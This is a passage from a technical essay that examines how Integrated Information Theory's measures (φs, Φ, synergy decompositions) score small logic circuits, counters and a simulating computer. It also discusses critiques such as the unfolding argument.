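The three circuits do not score equally under IIT 4.0. The whole-minus-sum score is an average over states and needs only a record of how a system behaved, whereas IIT 4.0's φs applies to one state at a time and depends on the rules that govern the units. The copy and XOR circuits both have a φs of 0 because they lack a return path. φs can't be calculated for the parity circuit as it stands, because IIT 4.0 requires the units' next states to be independent of each other given the present state, and in the parity circuit one unit's coin toss fixes the other's state.

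The tie between copying and XOR does apply to the 2008 measure, which gives both circuits 1 bit.

A circuit whose units do not affect each other can behave exactly like the parity circuit. Suppose each unit keeps or flips its own state, and a single coin toss decides for both. The pair then goes from 00 to 00 or 11, and from 01 to 01 or 10, as in the parity circuit. The units share only a source of noise. The whole-minus-sum score is still 1 bit, all of it synergy, although the circuit has no transfer between the units, no two-way dependence, and no unit that combines their states. If the coin is treated as a fixed condition, as IIT treats anything outside the system, the pair's φs is 0.

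Mediano and colleagues state that their method describes what a system does, not how it is built, and that a causal reading requires data from interventions and further assumptions. The method is therefore useful for brain recordings, where the wiring is mostly unknown, but high synergy in such data does not establish that any part of the brain computes jointly.

### Choosing a definition of redundancy

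Mutual information and the ordinary decomposition give 15 equations for the 16 types. The ordinary decomposition needs a definition of redundancy, and the last equation needs that definition extended to two sources and two targets. Researchers have proposed many definitions, and some of the properties they want a definition to have are incompatible. Mediano and colleagues compare the choice to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics and recommend checking results under several definitions. They mainly use the minimum rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give separately. A second definition produced very similar corrected scores across the 1,053 datasets (correlation 0.95).

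The agreement on data, which was found using Gaussian models, doesn't extend to small logic circuits. In the copying pair, two independent bits change places, so one would expect 1 bit of transfer in each direction and nothing else. The minimum rule does give these 2 bits. But each bit's previous state gives 1 bit of information about the pair's next state, so the rule also finds 1 bit of redundancy between the two bits, even though they are independent. Solving the equations then yields 2 bits of synergy that stays synergy, 1 bit each for redundancy that becomes synergy and synergy that becomes redundancy, and −1 bit for each of four other types. These numbers are hard to interpret, and this circuit is at the centre of the dispute over IIT.

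Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano proposed starting from synergy instead in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (November 2026). For two inputs and one output, they build two simplified models, each letting the output depend on only one input. They then blend the models by multiplying their probabilities, with adjustable weights, and rescaling. Synergy is the relative entropy between the true distribution and the closest blend.

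With XOR, every simplified model and every blend of them makes outputs 0 and 1 equally likely. The two inputs together determine the true output, so the synergy is 1 bit. With COPY, one simplified model is exact, so the synergy is 0. To measure synergy that stays synergy, Liardi and colleagues blend four models, each missing one of the four links between a previous and a next state. For the parity circuit, all four models make the 16 combinations of previous and next state equally likely, but only 8 can occur in the circuit, so the distance is log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.

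The method gave the expected answer on every Boolean circuit that Liardi and colleagues report. Two units that each flip their own state showed only unique information that stayed in place. The parity circuit showed only synergy that stayed synergy, and the XOR circuit showed only synergy that became unique information. Two units that always match showed only redundancy. A time-reversed XOR circuit, in which one unit's previous state sets the parity of the pair's next state, showed only unique information that became synergy. Whole-minus-sum gives XOR and its reversal the same score, because swapping past and future leaves its formula unchanged.

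Exchanging the two outputs and relabelling their values turns the circuit of flipping units into the copying pair, so the result for flipping units implies that the geometric method gives the copying pair 2 bits of pure transfer. This is a clear improvement on the minimum rule.

This approach still involves a choice, because its geometric definition of synergy is one of several. For an AND gate with fair inputs, that definition gives 0.27 bits of synergy, compared with 0.5 under the minimum rule. The theory also strictly requires every combination of states to have a nonzero probability, so deterministic circuits need a small adjustment. The number of types grows so fast that a full decomposition is feasible only for small systems.

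Griffith's main synergy measure gave the XOR-and-copy circuit 0 despite its XOR unit, but this circuit causes trouble for any definition of synergy. Each unit's previous state alone gives 1 of the 2 bits about the pair's next state, so redundancy and synergy must be equal. But the XOR unit's next state contains 1 bit of synergy. Either the two previous states, which are independent coin tosses, carry a redundant bit, or some other type of information must be negative to cancel the synergy. Liardi and colleagues tested their method on circuits that each contain only one type of information, which don't raise this problem.

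### Does XOR destroy too much information?

In *Is Consciousness Computable?* (2014), Maguire, Moser and colleagues, including Griffith, object to XOR as the standard example of integration because it turns two bits into one and so loses information. If the brain combined each new stimulus with its existing state in this way, every experience would damage what was already stored. They argue that memory must be almost lossless, since otherwise repeated recall would wear it away.

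The objection is correct about a single XOR unit but not about circuits that contain one. The XOR-and-keep and XOR-and-copy circuits are reversible, so they lose no information. Loss doesn't distinguish XOR from copying either, because the copy circuit in this comparison also takes in two bits and preserves one. Unit 2's previous state is lost. Balduzzi and Tononi considered such loss unavoidable for neurons.

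The objection is stronger against synergy as a measure of integration. Maguire and colleagues prove that if an output preserves both of its inputs completely, synergy cannot exceed redundancy, and equals it if the inputs are independent. The same equality caused the difficulty with the XOR-and-copy circuit. It explains why a measure that finds no redundancy between independent inputs, such as Griffith's, gives 0 for every reversible circuit.

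Maguire and colleagues propose to measure integration by data compression instead. In a well-compressed file, no separate group of bits corresponds to the first word of the text, so changing that word means changing the whole file. Their measure, *edit distance*, is how little the encoding of a similar stimulus would help someone describe the encoding of the original. It is near 0 if the two encodings are almost the same, as when one detail of a digital photograph is altered, and 1 if the other encoding doesn't help. They expect a high value for human memory, because a surgeon could hardly remove the memory of yesterday's smell of chocolate without disturbing anything else.

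Edit distance cannot rank the small circuits, though, because it relies on the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. That length is defined only up to a constant, and no general procedure can compute it. Maguire and colleagues also prove that no computable process achieves complete lossless integration, and conclude that a computer could not model consciousness if consciousness is completely unified. The proof does not cover partial integration, and the difficulty of removing a single memory is evidence only that memories overlap.

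## Counting distinctions in rings, lattices and reversible circuits

In IIT 4.0, the copying pair and the circuit in which one unit computes XOR and the other copies both have a φs of 2 ibits. But φs only determines which set of units is a complex. Barrett and colleagues list two other outputs of an IIT 4.0 calculation: the structure of distinctions and relations, which IIT identifies with the experience, and that structure's total, Φ. If joint computation makes a system conceptually richer, the difference should appear in these two outputs.

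### From subsets to Φ

The analyst examines all 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets of a complex with n units. A subset in its present state is a *mechanism*. To find its effect, the analyst holds the mechanism in that state while all other units send random signals, with separate noise for each receiving unit. The mechanism then makes certain states of certain units more probable at the next step, and those units are a possible *purview*.

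The analyst next divides the mechanism into parts, lets each part act only on its own share of the purview, and calculates p × log₂(p/q), where p is the probability of the specified state before the cut and q is its probability afterwards. A single unit has no parts, so the cut separates it completely from its purview. The minimum partition sets the value for each purview, and the purview with the highest value is the mechanism's effect. A similar search through past states finds its cause. Albantakis and colleagues count a mechanism as a distinction only if it has both a cause and an effect, and its value, φd, is the smaller of the two values. The cause and effect must also agree with the states that the whole system specifies.

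Relations arise when causes or effects overlap on the same unit in the same state, including the cause and effect of a single distinction. To calculate a relation's value, the analyst divides each distinction's φd by the number of different units in its cause and effect, multiplies the result by the number of units in the overlap, and takes the lowest figure among the distinctions involved.

### The COPY-XOR gate

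A gate with two inputs and two outputs shows what the first of these steps can detect. Output C copies input A, and output D is the XOR of A and B. No information is lost, since C reveals A, and C and D together reveal B. *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism* (Albantakis, Prentner and Durham, 2023) analyses this gate as the ordinary counterpart of a quantum gate. In the paper's example, A is on and B is off, so both outputs turn on.

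| Mechanism | What it specifies | Integrated information (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | C will be on | 1 |
| Input B | nothing | 0 |
| Inputs A and B | C and D will be on | 1 |
| Output C | A was on | 1 |
| Output D | A and B were in opposite states | 0.5 |
| Outputs C and D | A was on and B was off | 1 |

B has no effect of its own because D is equally likely to be on or off if A is random. The two inputs together do have an effect, since separating them randomizes D and loses 1 ibit. D's cause has a value of only half an ibit because either of two input patterns could have turned D on, each with probability one half.

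In two COPY gates, each input specifies its own output, and each output its own input, with 1 ibit each. The pairs specify nothing further, because a cut can leave each wire intact. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham find the same pattern in three parallel COPY gates, where only single units specify anything. The COPY-XOR gate and the two COPY gates both transmit 2 bits, and their effects add up to 2 ibits in both cases, but different subsets have those effects.

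Because IIT also examines D by itself, it detects a combination that Griffith's main synergy measure misses here, as in every reversible circuit.

The gate is also its own reverse, because applying it twice restores the inputs, yet it has two effects and three causes. This difference comes from how IIT handles noise. If B is off and A is random, C and D always end up in the same state. In IIT, this correlation doesn't count as an effect of B, because it comes from A feeding both outputs. When D is on, A and B must have been in opposite states, and this correlation does count, because D takes input from both.

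### Closing the loop

The gate as it stands can't be a complex, because its outputs never return to its inputs. Feeding D back into A and C back into B turns it into the XOR-and-copy circuit. When both units are off, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

Unit A, which computes XOR, specifies an effect, that B will be off, with 1 ibit, and a cause, that both units were off, with 0.5 ibits. Its φd is the smaller of these values, 0.5 ibits. Unit B has a cause but no effect of its own, so it has no distinction. The pair has a distinction worth 1 ibit, whose cause and effect each cover both units. The two distinctions add up to 1.5 ibits.

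There are three relations. A's cause and effect overlap on unit B, which adds 0.25 ibits. The pair's cause and effect overlap on both units, which adds 1. The two distinctions also overlap with each other on both units, but A's distinction has only 0.25 ibits per unit, so this relation adds 0.5. In total, Φ is 3.25 ibits.

The copying pair also has two distinctions, one for each unit, each worth 1 ibit. Each distinction's cause and effect fall on the same unit, so each has a relation to itself worth another 1 ibit, and Φ is 4. The structure distinguishes the two circuits where φs does not, because only the XOR circuit has a distinction that two units specify jointly, but the copying pair has the higher Φ.

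With three units the order is reversed. In the earlier three-unit circuit, A and B each take the XOR of the other two units, and C computes the parity of all three. When all its units are off, this circuit has three distinctions, with values of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 ibits, and its Φ is 7.33. A copying ring of three units also has three distinctions, but its Φ is only 4.5. Joint computation can therefore raise Φ, but not in every circuit.

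### When Φ has several values

The figure of 3.25 depends on which purview the analyst chooses for the pair. In the XOR-and-copy circuit, the pair specifies the next state of unit A alone just as irreducibly as it specifies the next state of both units. If the analyst uses the smaller purview, the overlaps shrink and Φ is 2.75.

Such ties caused more trouble in IIT 3.0, where the system's score was a distance between two sets of concepts. If a concept had several equally good causes, the score depended on which one the analyst used. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, described this as the underdetermination of Φ. One example is a circuit of an AND unit and an OR unit that each take input from both units. With both units off, the AND unit's past state, the OR unit's past state and the two together are equally good causes for the AND unit. Ties like this one allow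 81 sets of concepts for the intact circuit and nine for each cut, which give 83 different values of Φ. Some of these values are zero and others are positive, so the definition did not determine whether the circuit was integrated. In a check of ten published values, only the one for a photodiode was unique.

In IIT 4.0 these ties cannot affect whether a system is integrated, because φs compares probabilities for the whole system and doesn't use the list of distinctions. The AND–OR circuit has a φs of 0 in every state. To calculate Φ, the analyst first discards tied causes and effects that conflict with the state the whole system specifies. If a tie remains, the analyst applies the principle of maximal existence again and chooses the option with the highest Φ.

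This makes Φ unique by convention. Albantakis and colleagues still list ties in symmetrical systems among the choices open to further evaluation. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) translates the definitions of IIT 4.0 into the language of a proof-checking program. In this version, too, Φ can depend on how ties are broken, and Mayeux defines a separate quantity for the maximum over all ways of breaking them. The rule seems reasonable for comparing circuits, but it is harder to accept as a fact about how much experience there is, because 2.75 and 3.25 fit the same circuit in the same state equally well.

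### A copying ring and a lattice

Albantakis and colleagues compare networks of six noisy units to show how wiring affects φs and Φ. A unit is more likely to turn on when the weighted sum of its inputs is higher. In each of these networks, one unit is on and five are off. The table shows two of them and a five-unit network from the same paper.

| Network | Distinctions | Relations | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
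| Copying ring, six units | 6 of 63 | 4 | 7.65 |
| Specialized lattice, six units | 27 of 63 | over 1.5 million | 11,452 |
| Five-unit network | 23 of 31 | 13,740 | 22.26 |

The ring has a higher φs than the five-unit network (1.74 versus 1.1), yet the five-unit network has almost three times the Φ. Two three-unit binary counters in the paper both have a φs of 2 ibits, but their Φ values are 21.01 and 3.64.

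The ring's Φ can be reconstructed from its wiring. Each unit copies its neighbour correctly with a probability of 0.982, so its distinction contributes 0.982 × log₂(0.982 ÷ 0.5) = 0.956 ibits, and the six distinctions add up to 5.74. Each unit's effect is on the next unit in the ring, which is also the cause of the unit after that. This effect and cause overlap only if the first and third units are in the same state. Only one unit is on, so the states differ in two of the six pairs. The other four pairs each have a relation that adds 0.478, which brings the total to 7.65.

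In a noise-free copying ring whose units are all in the same state, each unit contributes 1 ibit through its distinction and, on average, half an ibit through relations. Φ is therefore 1.5 times the number of units in any such ring of three or more units, while φs stays at 2.

The lattice scores much higher than the ring because it has distinctions that several units specify jointly, and the ring has none. A circuit cannot have joint distinctions if each of its units has only one input. In such a circuit, some cut always leaves every unit in the purview connected to its single source, so a group of units never specifies more than its members do separately. The circuit therefore has at most one distinction per unit, however it is wired. Because joint distinctions require units that depend on several others, the structure does in this respect reflect something close to joint computation.

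It is only close, because the inputs don't have to be combined. Suppose that at each step a unit copies one of two inputs, chosen at random. If both inputs are on, the unit is certain to turn on. If only one of them is known to be on, the probability is 3/4. The two inputs therefore have a joint effect of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 ibits, although the unit relays only one of them at each step. Converging wires are enough to produce this effect, without a gate such as AND or XOR.

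Distinctions also count only if the units form a complex, and in the other six-unit networks, the six units together do not. In one network, five units can signal each other only through the sixth, and the network breaks up into one complex of two units and four complexes of one. Another consists of three weakly linked pairs. Each pair is its own complex, with two or three distinctions and at most five relations. A slightly altered version of the lattice has a φs of 0.15 as a whole, but four of its units together have 0.27. These four are the complex, so IIT disregards whatever the six units specify together.

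The lattice's exact Φ shouldn't be given much weight, because it changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint that Albantakis and colleagues posted in December 2022, the same lattice had 24 distinctions, just over 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747. In the published version, it has three more distinctions and a Φ that is 70% higher, while the ring's values are unchanged. In the five-unit network, turning off one particular unit raised Φ in the preprint but lowers it in the published version. The lattice is far richer than the ring in both versions, and the example supports this large difference, a factor of about a thousand.

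### Reversible circuits that carry the same 3 bits

The ring and the lattice differ both in structure and in how reliably one state leads to another. In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) remove the difference in reliability by considering all 40,320 reversible circuits of three binary units, especially the 5,040 that pass through all eight states before returning to the start. Each of these carries 3 bits from one moment to the next, the maximum for three units.

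Their calculation predates IIT 4.0 and is simpler. It adds up the irreducible information, in ordinary bits, that every subset specifies about the past and the future. It includes subsets that specify only one of the two, and it doesn't count relations. A separate system-level score measures how much of this information the least damaging one-way cut removes. The table shows four circuits that pass through all eight states. The sums for causes and effects apply when the first unit, A, is off and the other two, B and C, are on.

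| Rules in the circuit | Causes (bits) | Effects (bits) | System-level score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units each copy or invert one input | 3.92 | 3.19 | 0 |
| One unit copies, another computes XOR | 4.42 | 3.21 | 0.84 |
| One unit inverts its own state | 5.16 | 3.42 | 0 |
| Every unit combines all three | 6.66 | 3.77 | 1.50 |

In both the first and last circuits, the present state of all three units completely determines the next state. In the first circuit, A's present state alone determines A's next state, and B's alone determines C's. Five of the seven subsets of units specify causes and four specify effects. In the last circuit, knowing one unit's state raises the probability of each unit's next state only to 3/4, but each pair of units determines the next state of one unit exactly. All seven subsets specify both causes and effects.

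With the total held at 3 bits, the circuit whose units all combine their inputs has the richest list, and the one that relies most on copying and inverting has the poorest. Albantakis and Tononi also connect greater composition with more complex rules. These circuits are better evidence than the lattice that richness follows computation, but there are only four, and they were picked to illustrate the range. The third circuit, however, has a longer list than the second but a system-level score of 0, because its inverting unit receives nothing back from the others.

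Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe a related limit, the *differentiation capacity* of a complex, which is the upper bound on the sum of the values of all the different distinctions and relations it can specify across its states. They compare it to the capacity of a communication channel. The reversible circuits suggest that this comparison is loose, because channels with the same capacity can differ widely in what their parts specify.

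Albantakis and Tononi also compared each reversible circuit with the one that runs through the same states backwards. In more than half of these pairs, the circuits differ in total information, the system-level score, or both. In one pair, the original circuit has an XOR unit and a unit that turns on when its inputs match, and it lacks two of the possible connections. In its reverse, each of the three units depends on input from all three. The gates have to change because COPY and NOT are the only one-output gates that can be reversed individually.

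A circuit and its reverse pass through the same states and carry the same information, so a difference in richness between them shows that the measure depends on the rules of the individual units. The difference is not an error in itself, because the two circuits may well compute different things.

### Richer concepts or more overlap

A list can have more joint distinctions without having more varied ones. The same 2019 paper contains a circuit with a majority unit, a unit that copies it and an XOR unit. The circuit carries 2.5 bits, but in one state its subsets specify 8.81 bits about the past and future. Part of the excess is repetition. The copying unit and the XOR unit both raise the probability that the majority unit will turn on, and the sum includes both contributions even where they would be redundant by an ordinary measure of information.

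Albantakis and Tononi defend the repetition. An outside observer who knows the state of the whole can infer the state of every part, but they argue that the circuit can't do this. Information about a part exists for the circuit only if some mechanism specifies that part and nothing else. This is a fair reason to list joint and single constraints separately, but a less convincing reason to count two units separately when they specify the same thing about the same third unit.

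Relations multiply the repetition in IIT 4.0. No distinction in a six-unit network can contribute more than 36 ibits, the largest number of connections a cut could sever. The lattice's 27 distinctions can therefore contribute at most 972 of its 11,452 ibits, and the rest must come from relations. If 20 distinctions all include one unit in the same state, they form over a million relations, one for every group of two or more. Adding a very weak distinction that also includes that unit in that state, with only 0.001 ibits per unit, creates about another million relations of 0.001 ibits each and raises Φ by more than 1,000. A constraint that hardly affects what the circuit does can therefore change Φ greatly.

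Mayeux proves that Φ can be very large in a ring where each unit takes input from itself and the next two units in one direction, and turns on if an odd number of the three were on. If the ring has at least eight units and their number is not a multiple of three, it is reversible and forms a complex. The whole ring has a φs above 4, and every smaller set of its units has a φs below 4. When all N units are on, Φ is at least 2^(⌊N²/8⌋ − N) ÷ (2N) − 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 20 units this is more than 26 million ibits.

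A noise-free copying ring of 20 units in the same state has a Φ of 30. Both rings carry 20 bits, and in both rings every unit follows the same rule. So Φ can separate copying from computing by a factor of nearly a million, while their values of φs are much closer. (Under the 2025 revision neither ring would be a complex, since all noise-free circuits have a φs of 0.)

The parity ring's Φ is far higher than the copying ring's because of how heavily its distinctions overlap, not because of their variety. Mayeux proves that the parity ring's only irreducible mechanisms are unbroken stretches of at least three neighbouring units. With 20 units there are at most 341 of these: 20 of each length from 3 to 19, plus the whole ring. The parity ring therefore has at most about 17 times as many distinctions as the copying ring. Stretches of the same length differ only in position, so there are just 18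 kinds.

IIT's proponents would not regard this as a defect. Albantakis and Tononi describe the experience of visual space as made of countless spots of every size, which touch, overlap and contain one another. Overlapping stretches of a ring have a similar arrangement, and on this view their sameness is part of what makes space feel extended. This may explain why overlap matters for experiences of space. But every unit in the parity ring applies the same rule to three neighbouring units, so a high Φ is poor evidence of the kind of conceptual richness the 2009 detectors suggested, in which different units picked out different features of their input.

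## Circuits that behave alike but are built differently

The parity ring and the copying ring compute different things, which might be why their scores differ. Comparing circuits that compute the same thing but are wired differently is a better test of whether integrated information measures computation. If it does, the circuits should have the same score, but their scores often differ.

### A counter, its replay and its copies

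In 2008, Balduzzi and Tononi described four units that count from 0 to 15 in binary and then start again. The first unit changes state at every step. The second changes if the first was on, the third if the first two were on, and the fourth if the first three were on. This counter scores either 4 bits or 0.19 bits on the 2008 measure, depending on its current state.

Both values come from the fourth unit. If a cut replaces its three inputs with noise, the unit changes state with probability 1/8, because it changes only when all three inputs are on. In most states of the counter, the fourth unit has just kept its previous state, which it would also do with probability 7/8 after the cut, so the cut loses only log₂(8/7) = 0.19 bits. If the fourth unit has just changed, the same cut loses log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the least damaging division, after the correction for size, is one that removes all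 4 bits. The fourth unit changes twice in 16 steps, so the counter scores 0.19 bits in 14 of its 16 states and 4 bits in the other two, an average of about 0.67 bits.

A replay can produce the same 16 patterns without any connections between units, and it scores 0 in every state. Each unit works through a stored list. The first alternates between off and on, and the fourth stays off for eight steps and on for the next eight. Nobody could tell the replay from the counter by watching, because every correlation between units is the same. Switching the first unit by hand would reveal the difference, because it would affect the other units in the counter but not in the replay.

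The stored lists complicate the comparison, because a unit that has one is not elementary. The 2008 measure covers only units without memory, and Balduzzi and Tononi insist that the analysis start from elementary parts. The fourth unit's list could be stored in a ring of eight units, seven that copy their neighbour's state and one that inverts it, and that ring would score 2 bits by itself. The replay would still score 0 as a whole, but it would contain a part with more integrated information than the counter has in most of its states.

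Balduzzi and Tononi also shuffled the order of the 16 patterns. A circuit that produces the shuffled order needs denser wiring and more complicated rules, and it scores 4 bits in every state. They connect the higher score with the more complex interactions. But the shuffled circuit still goes through 16 states in a fixed cycle, so it is the same counter with its states renamed. A device that had to act on every sixteenth pulse could use either circuit.

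In IIT 3.0 and later versions, the original counter scores 0 in every state, like the replay. None of the counter's units affects an earlier one, so there is always a one-way cut that changes nothing.

A copy can also run alongside the original. Three AND gates, each with the other two as inputs, score 3 bits on the 2008 measure when only the third is on. Balduzzi and Tononi attach three more units that each copy one gate, and the six units together score 0. Each copy gives its gate's previous state exactly, so dividing the system into three pairs of a gate and its copy loses no information. Balduzzi and Tononi compare the attached units to photodiodes that take a snapshot of the gates.

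In their 2009 paper, Balduzzi and Tononi conclude that two systems with identical activity patterns may generate different experiences. Suppose each neuron in someone's brain had a separate unit that copied its state. Together, these units would reproduce the brain's whole pattern of activity one step later, but according to the theory they would have no experience, because they do not affect one another.

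### Removing the feedback from a counter

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, look for the equivalent in a pair of small circuits with the same number of units and the same pattern of transitions between states, where only one has feedback and a positive score. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, build such a pair for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after every eighth quarter. Both circuits store the count in three binary units but encode it differently.

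| Quarters since the barrier last lifted | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

For the circuit with feedback, Hanson and Walker assigned the codes at random and worked out each unit's rule from the eight resulting transitions. For example, the first quarter takes the circuit from 000 to 110, so the first two units must turn on when all three are off. With these codes, the first unit depends on the other two and they depend on it. The circuit has positive Φ in every state under IIT 3.0.

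For the circuit without feedback, they chose codes that let each unit ignore the units after it:

1. They split the counts into even and odd. An even count always leads to an odd one and an odd count to an even one, so a first unit that records the difference only has to invert its own state.
2. They split both halves again, into the groups {0, 4}, {2, 6}, {1, 5} and {3, 7}. Both members of a group always move on to the same next group. The second unit can therefore record this split by taking the XOR of the first unit's state and its own.
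3. The third unit separates the two members of each group. It changes state only if the first two units were both on.

The result is wired like the first three units of the 2008 counter. It has no feedback between units, so its Φ is 0 in every state.

Hanson and Walker's simplest example, from 2019, is less convincing. It pairs a circuit of an AND unit and an OR unit with one that replaces the AND unit with a unit that keeps its own state. They report a positive Φ for the AND–OR circuit, but in IIT 3.0 that value depends on how the analyst breaks ties, and in IIT 4.0 the circuit's φs is 0.

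Circuits from the earlier comparisons show the same thing under IIT 4.0. The copying pair leaves 00 and 11 unchanged and alternates between 01 and 10. The XOR-and-keep circuit leaves 00 and 10 unchanged and alternates between 01 and 11. Both have two states that never change and two that alternate, yet the copying pair has a φs of 2 ibits and the XOR-and-keep circuit has 0. The three-unit XOR circuit that scored 3 ibits also has a counterpart without feedback, in which the first unit keeps its state, the second takes the XOR of the first and itself, and the third takes the XOR of the second and itself. Both circuits have two states that never change, two that alternate and four that form a cycle, but the counterpart scores 0.

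Hanson and Walker conclude that a measure of consciousness must not change if only the labels of the states change. Taken strictly, this rules out not only IIT but also any measure based on whether each unit combines its inputs. That property depends on the labels too, since relabelling can turn two copying units into one that computes XOR and one that keeps its state. They suggest a measure that meets the requirement, called group complexity, which is the complexity of a circuit after it has been converted into a feedforward form. But they concede that it seems much too simple to quantify experience.

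A defender of IIT can reply, as with the copying pair and the self-keeping pair, that turning one circuit into the other would mean changing the wiring, not just the labels.

Hanson and Walker also overstate how general their construction is. They infer from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a result about breaking machines down into simpler ones, that every circuit with a positive Φ has a feedforward equivalent, though perhaps a larger one. This isn't true of deterministic circuits that contain only binary units and run without external input. If each unit receives input only from itself and earlier units, adding a unit either leaves the length of the circuit's cycle unchanged or doubles it, so every cycle length is a power of two. A copying ring of three units can repeat every three steps, so no such chain can match it indefinitely. The ring's decomposition under the theorem includes a component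 with three states, and building that component from binary units requires a loop between units.

They also hold that Φ doesn't depend on which gates carry out a unit's rule, but this is true only if each unit is treated as indivisible. In another of Balduzzi and Tononi's examples, a unit turns on if all eight of its inputs were on, and when it does, the system scores 8 bits on the 2008 measure. If the unit is built as a tree of two-input AND gates, the score is 1 bit, because the last gate receives everything through two connections. The measure therefore depends on construction even more than the tollbooth suggests.

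### The unfolding argument

According to Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, equivalences of this kind make IIT either false or untestable. Their argument concerns neural networks. Given enough units, networks with loops and feedforward networks can both approximate any input–output function. A feedforward network can therefore replace a network with loops, for instance by using a new layer for each pass through the loop. Doerig and colleagues call this *unfolding*. The argument has four premises:

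1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that are based on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any system with loops, there is a feedforward system with the same input–output function, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input–output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

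Doerig and colleagues argue that a theory identifying consciousness with a causal structure, such as one with feedback, is either false or outside science. If its proponents accept that an unfolded network can be conscious, the theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment can support them.

In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the original tissue would have sent. The patient still enjoys the sound of rain and passes every hearing test. IIT implies that the patient's experience of sound has changed, but nothing the patient says or does would show it.

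Doerig and colleagues also make the argument in reverse. They insert a device with high φ into a feedforward network, then add layers that undo its effect on the output. The network behaves as before but now contains a complex. If that complex had the right structure, the network could report seeing a cat while the complex experienced the smell of ham. According to IIT, only the inserted device has the experience, and the layers that produce the report are outside it. This makes the example less paradoxical, but the report is still completely separate from the experience.

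The second premise needs a limit on time. A feedforward network without memory in its units can respond only to a fixed stretch of past input, so a longer experiment needs more layers. Every experiment ends, so the argument survives, but the unfolded brain could be enormous. Doerig and colleagues use this cost to explain why integrated information may follow consciousness in humans without being identical to it. Brains have to fit inside skulls, and networks with loops usually need fewer neurons. (Some artificial agents evolved in simulations do without feedback, though.)

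The argument is weakest in the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Researchers can't start by assuming that a brain measure indicates consciousness, but they can measure brain activity and reports separately and check whether the two vary together as a theory predicts. IIT could fail such a test, for example if integrated information were higher in deep anaesthesia than in wakefulness. Researchers could also distinguish an unfolded brain from a normal one by looking inside. The argument therefore doesn't show that IIT is untestable, but it does show that no behavioural experiment could confirm what IIT implies about an unfolded brain. Measuring the brain's wiring would confirm only that it is wired differently.

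Theories other than IIT also face this problem. Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is broadcast to many parts of the brain, because feedforward networks can broadcast too. But a gigantic table listing the right response to every possible history of inputs would behave just like a system that broadcasts information, without broadcasting any itself. A theory on which the table isn't conscious would also rely on a difference that behaviour doesn't reveal.

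IIT's proponents accept that functionally equivalent systems can differ in experience. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, share Mørch's strategy of testing the theory in people first and then extending it to animals and machines. But healthy human brains all have feedback, so tests on them can support a link between integrated information and experience without showing whether a system with the same function and no feedback would lack experience.

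In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) add that IIT undermines its own axioms. The axioms rest on reports of experience, but if experience can change without any change in what people say, those reports are unreliable. A defender could answer that the axioms rest on experience itself, which each person has before reporting it. But an unfolded brain would also write that its experience was unified and beyond doubt, so a written defence of the axioms is no evidence that its author is conscious.

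Herzog and colleagues also argue that consciousness has no causal power if IIT is true. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) argues instead that only something that exists for itself, as a complex does, can truly cause anything. On this view, a conscious person causes an action but an unfolded duplicate does not, even though their bodies move the same way. This answers the objection in IIT's own terms, but whether something is a cause in this sense makes no difference to how it behaves.

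### A computer that simulates four units

An ordinary computer running a program is a more realistic case than an unfolded brain. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small circuit with a computer that simulates it exactly. The circuit has four binary units, called P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 units and, like a standard computer, stores its program in memory. Its data registers hold the simulated states of the four units, and other registers hold the circuit's transition table. A multiplexer, which selects among its inputs, combines the two to find the next state. Buffer units hold the result until a clock lets the data registers update. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the circuit, but it reproduces the circuit's sequence of states indefinitely.

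The four units of the original circuit form one complex, with many distinctions and relations and a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6 ibits.

The computer does contain loops, since each result returns to the data registers, but a loop somewhere in a system doesn't give the whole system a positive φs. A clock that drives the other parts without being affected by them is enough to make φs 0. Adding a wire back to the clock might not raise φs much, because Marshall and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to the computer's modular design and to bottlenecks between its parts. Tononi and Koch similarly suspected in *Consciousness* that computers would break up into many small complexes because digital components have few inputs and outputs.

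Marshall and colleagues also had the computer simulate four units that follow Rule 110, a simple rule that updates each cell in a row based on its own state and its neighbours'. This circuit has a very different cause–effect structure from the first, but the computer's small structures stayed much the same. In principle, a larger computer of the same design could simulate any circuit, so Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce human behaviour without human experience. According to IIT, this might hold even if the computer simulated every neuron.

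Marshall and colleagues report that analyzing the computer in less detail does not recover the original circuit. The level of detail matters because IIT allows several small units to form a larger one that updates more slowly, and the system that counts is the one with the highest φs at any level. One could therefore object that the analysis is too detailed and should use a grouping that follows the four simulated units over eight updates. However, the larger units that meet IIT's requirements do not line up with the simulated ones, and the bottlenecks remain.

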